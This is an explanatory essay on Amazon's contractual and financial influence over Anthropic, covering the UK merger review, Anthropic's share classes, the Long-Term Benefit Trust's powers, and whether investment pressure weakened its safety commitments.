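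## How much say Amazon has over Anthropic and its safety mission

Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board, and its shares generally carry no vote. But it has a contractual right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about those issues with the company. Amazon disclosed these rights to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority in April 2024, and the authority described them that autumn in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

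Anthropic can ignore Amazon's advice, but only part of the list of Amazon's rights is public. At the companies' request, the authority blacked out examples of the issues Amazon may raise and something else Anthropic had agreed to do. It also blacked out a third group of rights, which come from five separate clauses, according to a footnote. Those rights could be routine, such as a right to financial reports, or they could give Amazon real power over certain decisions.

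Anthropic published more of its contracts when it filed for its listing in October 2026, again with large parts blacked out. Rijo reported that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, which rewards Anthropic for selling more. The money still available from Amazon depends on how much computing capacity Amazon delivers. Zinner (2026) wrote in *Anthropic After the IPO* that suppliers have contractual rights beyond those that come with their shares, but the existence of those rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

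### The British merger decision

The Competition and Markets Authority investigated because its staff saw a reasonable chance that the partnership was a merger in legal terms and would substantially reduce competition. In 2024, it could send a completed deal to an in-depth investigation only if the deal met three conditions:

- The two businesses had come under common ownership or control.
- The target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, or the two companies together accounted for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service in the UK.
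- No more than four months had passed since the deal, or since the authority received the key facts about it.

A company can have control over another in this sense without any votes. The lowest level that counts is material influence, which is the ability to affect another company's strategic direction and how it sets and pursues its commercial goals. The authority judges the whole relationship case by case and gives more weight to its substance than to its legal form. It wrote that a computing or distribution contract may give a cloud company material influence over an AI developer if the contract makes the developer dependent enough. Amazon's consultation and advice rights could also contribute to a finding of material influence.

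Amazon consistently told the authority that it had not acquired material influence. CCIA, a technology trade group whose members include Amazon, supported that position in a submission. It noted that Amazon was taking a minority stake, that the deal was not exclusive, and that Anthropic had other partners and could add more. It argued that influence should be judged by objective signs such as a majority of the equity, board seats or veto rights. It also warned that a long investigation would delay Anthropic's funding and weaken a competitor to larger AI developers.

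These are good arguments that Amazon lacks outright control, but weaker arguments that it lacks material influence, which the authority can find without any of the signs on CCIA's list. CCIA was also judging the partnership "as announced thus far", so it could not consider rights that Amazon had disclosed privately.

On 27 September 2024 the authority closed the case without deciding whether Amazon had material influence, because the partnership met neither size test. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million. The authority also tried several ways of defining the companies' products and measuring their shares, and found no basis for a combined share of 25%.

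Eight weeks later Amazon agreed to invest the second $4 billion. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission had also gathered their confidential evidence before that deal, so neither agency examined the contracts behind the $14 billion that Amazon has invested since the first $4 billion. Anthropic would probably meet the turnover test for a new British review. It had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and if only 1% of that came from the UK, it would be $170 million. The four-month limit would be a bigger obstacle for the older investments.

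### Who controls Anthropic

According to Anthropic's registration statement, the company has five classes of stock, and most of the power over it lies in two shares that carry no claim on its profits.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | Together, 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
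| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. The other three are elected by a general vote, which the founders can win without anyone else's support. Amazon does not vote in either election. An outside buyer of its shares would generally get votes, but they would be part of the 49.9% that all Class A holders share.

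Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' share by issuing more stock, and the share keeps its 50.1% even if the founders give away nearly all their other shares. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share lapses once the number of founders in their company has stayed below three for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

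Anthropic wanted the share partly to insulate its leaders from outside shareholders, two people familiar with the matter told The Information for *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Some of that insulation will remain after the founders' share lapses, because the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, explains that companies once commonly used this structure against hostile takeovers.

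The Long-Term Benefit Trust is older than the founders' share. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it is meant to help align the company's governance with its mission, and its power over the board was to grow in stages until it could choose a majority. The lawyers who drafted the Trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders expected AI might soon become immensely powerful.

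Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit. Four of the five seats were filled at the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the trustees are independent of its management and investors.

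The Trust has not always used all of its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, noted that as of early October, one of the four board seats the Trust fills had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties. One of the shareholders' three directors represented investors with voting preferred stock. Amazon had no votes, so it had no part in choosing that director either.

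### Who could overrule the Trust

For years, the main worry about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was that investors could get rid of it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not check because Anthropic had not published the Trust's full terms.

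Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, wrote that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust and remove its directors, in a paper described by Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*. They saw this power as a strength, and Fried expected it to keep the trustees from going too far.

The paper used Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overruled them and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried argues that guardians whom investors cannot restrain may provoke a fight that destroys their own mission. This also means that investors can limit the Trust without voting to end it, because the trustees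 will back down first.

It is unclear whether Amazon could have taken part in a supermajority vote to override the Trust. The company charter in force in October 2026 did not let shareholders do so, according to loops, who presumed that any such mechanism was in the unpublished trust agreement. Amazon held notes and non-voting stock, so it would have counted towards a supermajority only if that agreement included non-voting investors.

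The trust's secrecy drew complaints until just before the listing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report from 22 October, described a trust that could block important company decisions under undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement.

Attention then moved from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Employees presumably have this power through Class E stock, which they lose if they join a rival. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. On this reading, Amazon has little formal power over the Trust, but the Trust is also a weak check on the people who negotiate with Amazon.

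Kevin Frazier, a law and AI specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the choice of trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which could protect the mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier also said he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The Trust can replace directors, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

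OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows the risk of relying on formal powers. Its board used its legal right to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and cloud provider, and the board reinstated Altman within days. Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and computing power, so it did not need to outvote anyone. Amazon, like Google, could make a similar offer if Anthropic's trustees and employees fell out.

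### Whether the money bends the mission

Critics of the investment argue that the money speeds up a dangerous race by helping Anthropic build more powerful models. They also argue that investors' expectations push the company to put sales ahead of caution, and that Amazon, as a supplier, can hinder Anthropic without a vote.

Anthropic still argues, as it did in 2023, that safety research needs leading models and therefore capital. This is a reasonable case for raising money if the most important safety problems appear in the most capable models and outside researchers cannot get good enough access to another developer's models. But it also makes commercial success part of the safety mission, so whenever caution would slow the company down, its managers can argue that falling behind would be worse for safety.

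Mowshowitz saw this reasoning in the registration statement. He described Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and wrote that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. He also thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. His reading supports the argument about a race, but Amazon's part in that race depends on what would have happened without its money, a question that divided the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023.

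Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some protection from commercial pressure. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors had a duty to accept, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests against the price.

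They also have wide discretion to decide what counts as a benefit to humanity, which is much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". She wondered whether American developers would loosen their models' safeguards to compete with more permissive Chinese ones. Anthropic would face that pressure from customers and rivals even if Amazon had no stake in it.

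Amazon's funding probably gave it the most leverage over Anthropic at the beginning. Its first payment was about as much as Anthropic had raised until then, and for the next six months Amazon could choose whether to invest the rest, which gave Anthropic a reason to keep Amazon satisfied.

By late 2026 Anthropic needed Amazon's money far less. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's funds before the listing at $131 billion, and Zinner reported that the share sales would add about $117 billion after costs. Anthropic had to pay about $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year after September 2026, which it could cover without the $15 billion still available from Amazon. The cash does less to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Amazon as a supplier.

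### Bills, a military dispute and a weaker promise

Anthropic differed from much of the technology industry on California's AI safety bills. SB 1047, proposed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic first asked legislators to soften the bill, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower bill, later enacted, that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

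Technology trade groups opposed both bills. Their position is weak evidence of what Amazon wanted, and even weaker evidence of what Amazon told Anthropic. But Anthropic publicly supported regulation while it owed Amazon billions of dollars.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War in early 2026 was a harder test, because it put revenue at risk. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Amazon had commercial reasons to want a quick settlement, since it sells cloud services to the government and had offered Claude in its regions for classified work. It may have urged compromise in private, as its consultation rights would allow, but in April it increased both its investment in Anthropic and the computing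 power it had agreed to supply.

The changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy give critics a stronger case. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a version that dropped the promise to pause even if its competitors didn't. It argued that if careful developers stopped on their own, less careful ones would set the pace. Critics replied that Anthropic had dropped the promise just as keeping it was becoming expensive.

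Mowshowitz found a similar position in the registration statement that October. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it would take the other steps it had proposed for "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did. A promise that depends on competitors is much weaker than one Anthropic can keep alone. Amazon could have contributed to this position without asking for it, because its money and chips helped Anthropic stay close to the leading developers, and a company in that position has more to lose by pausing.
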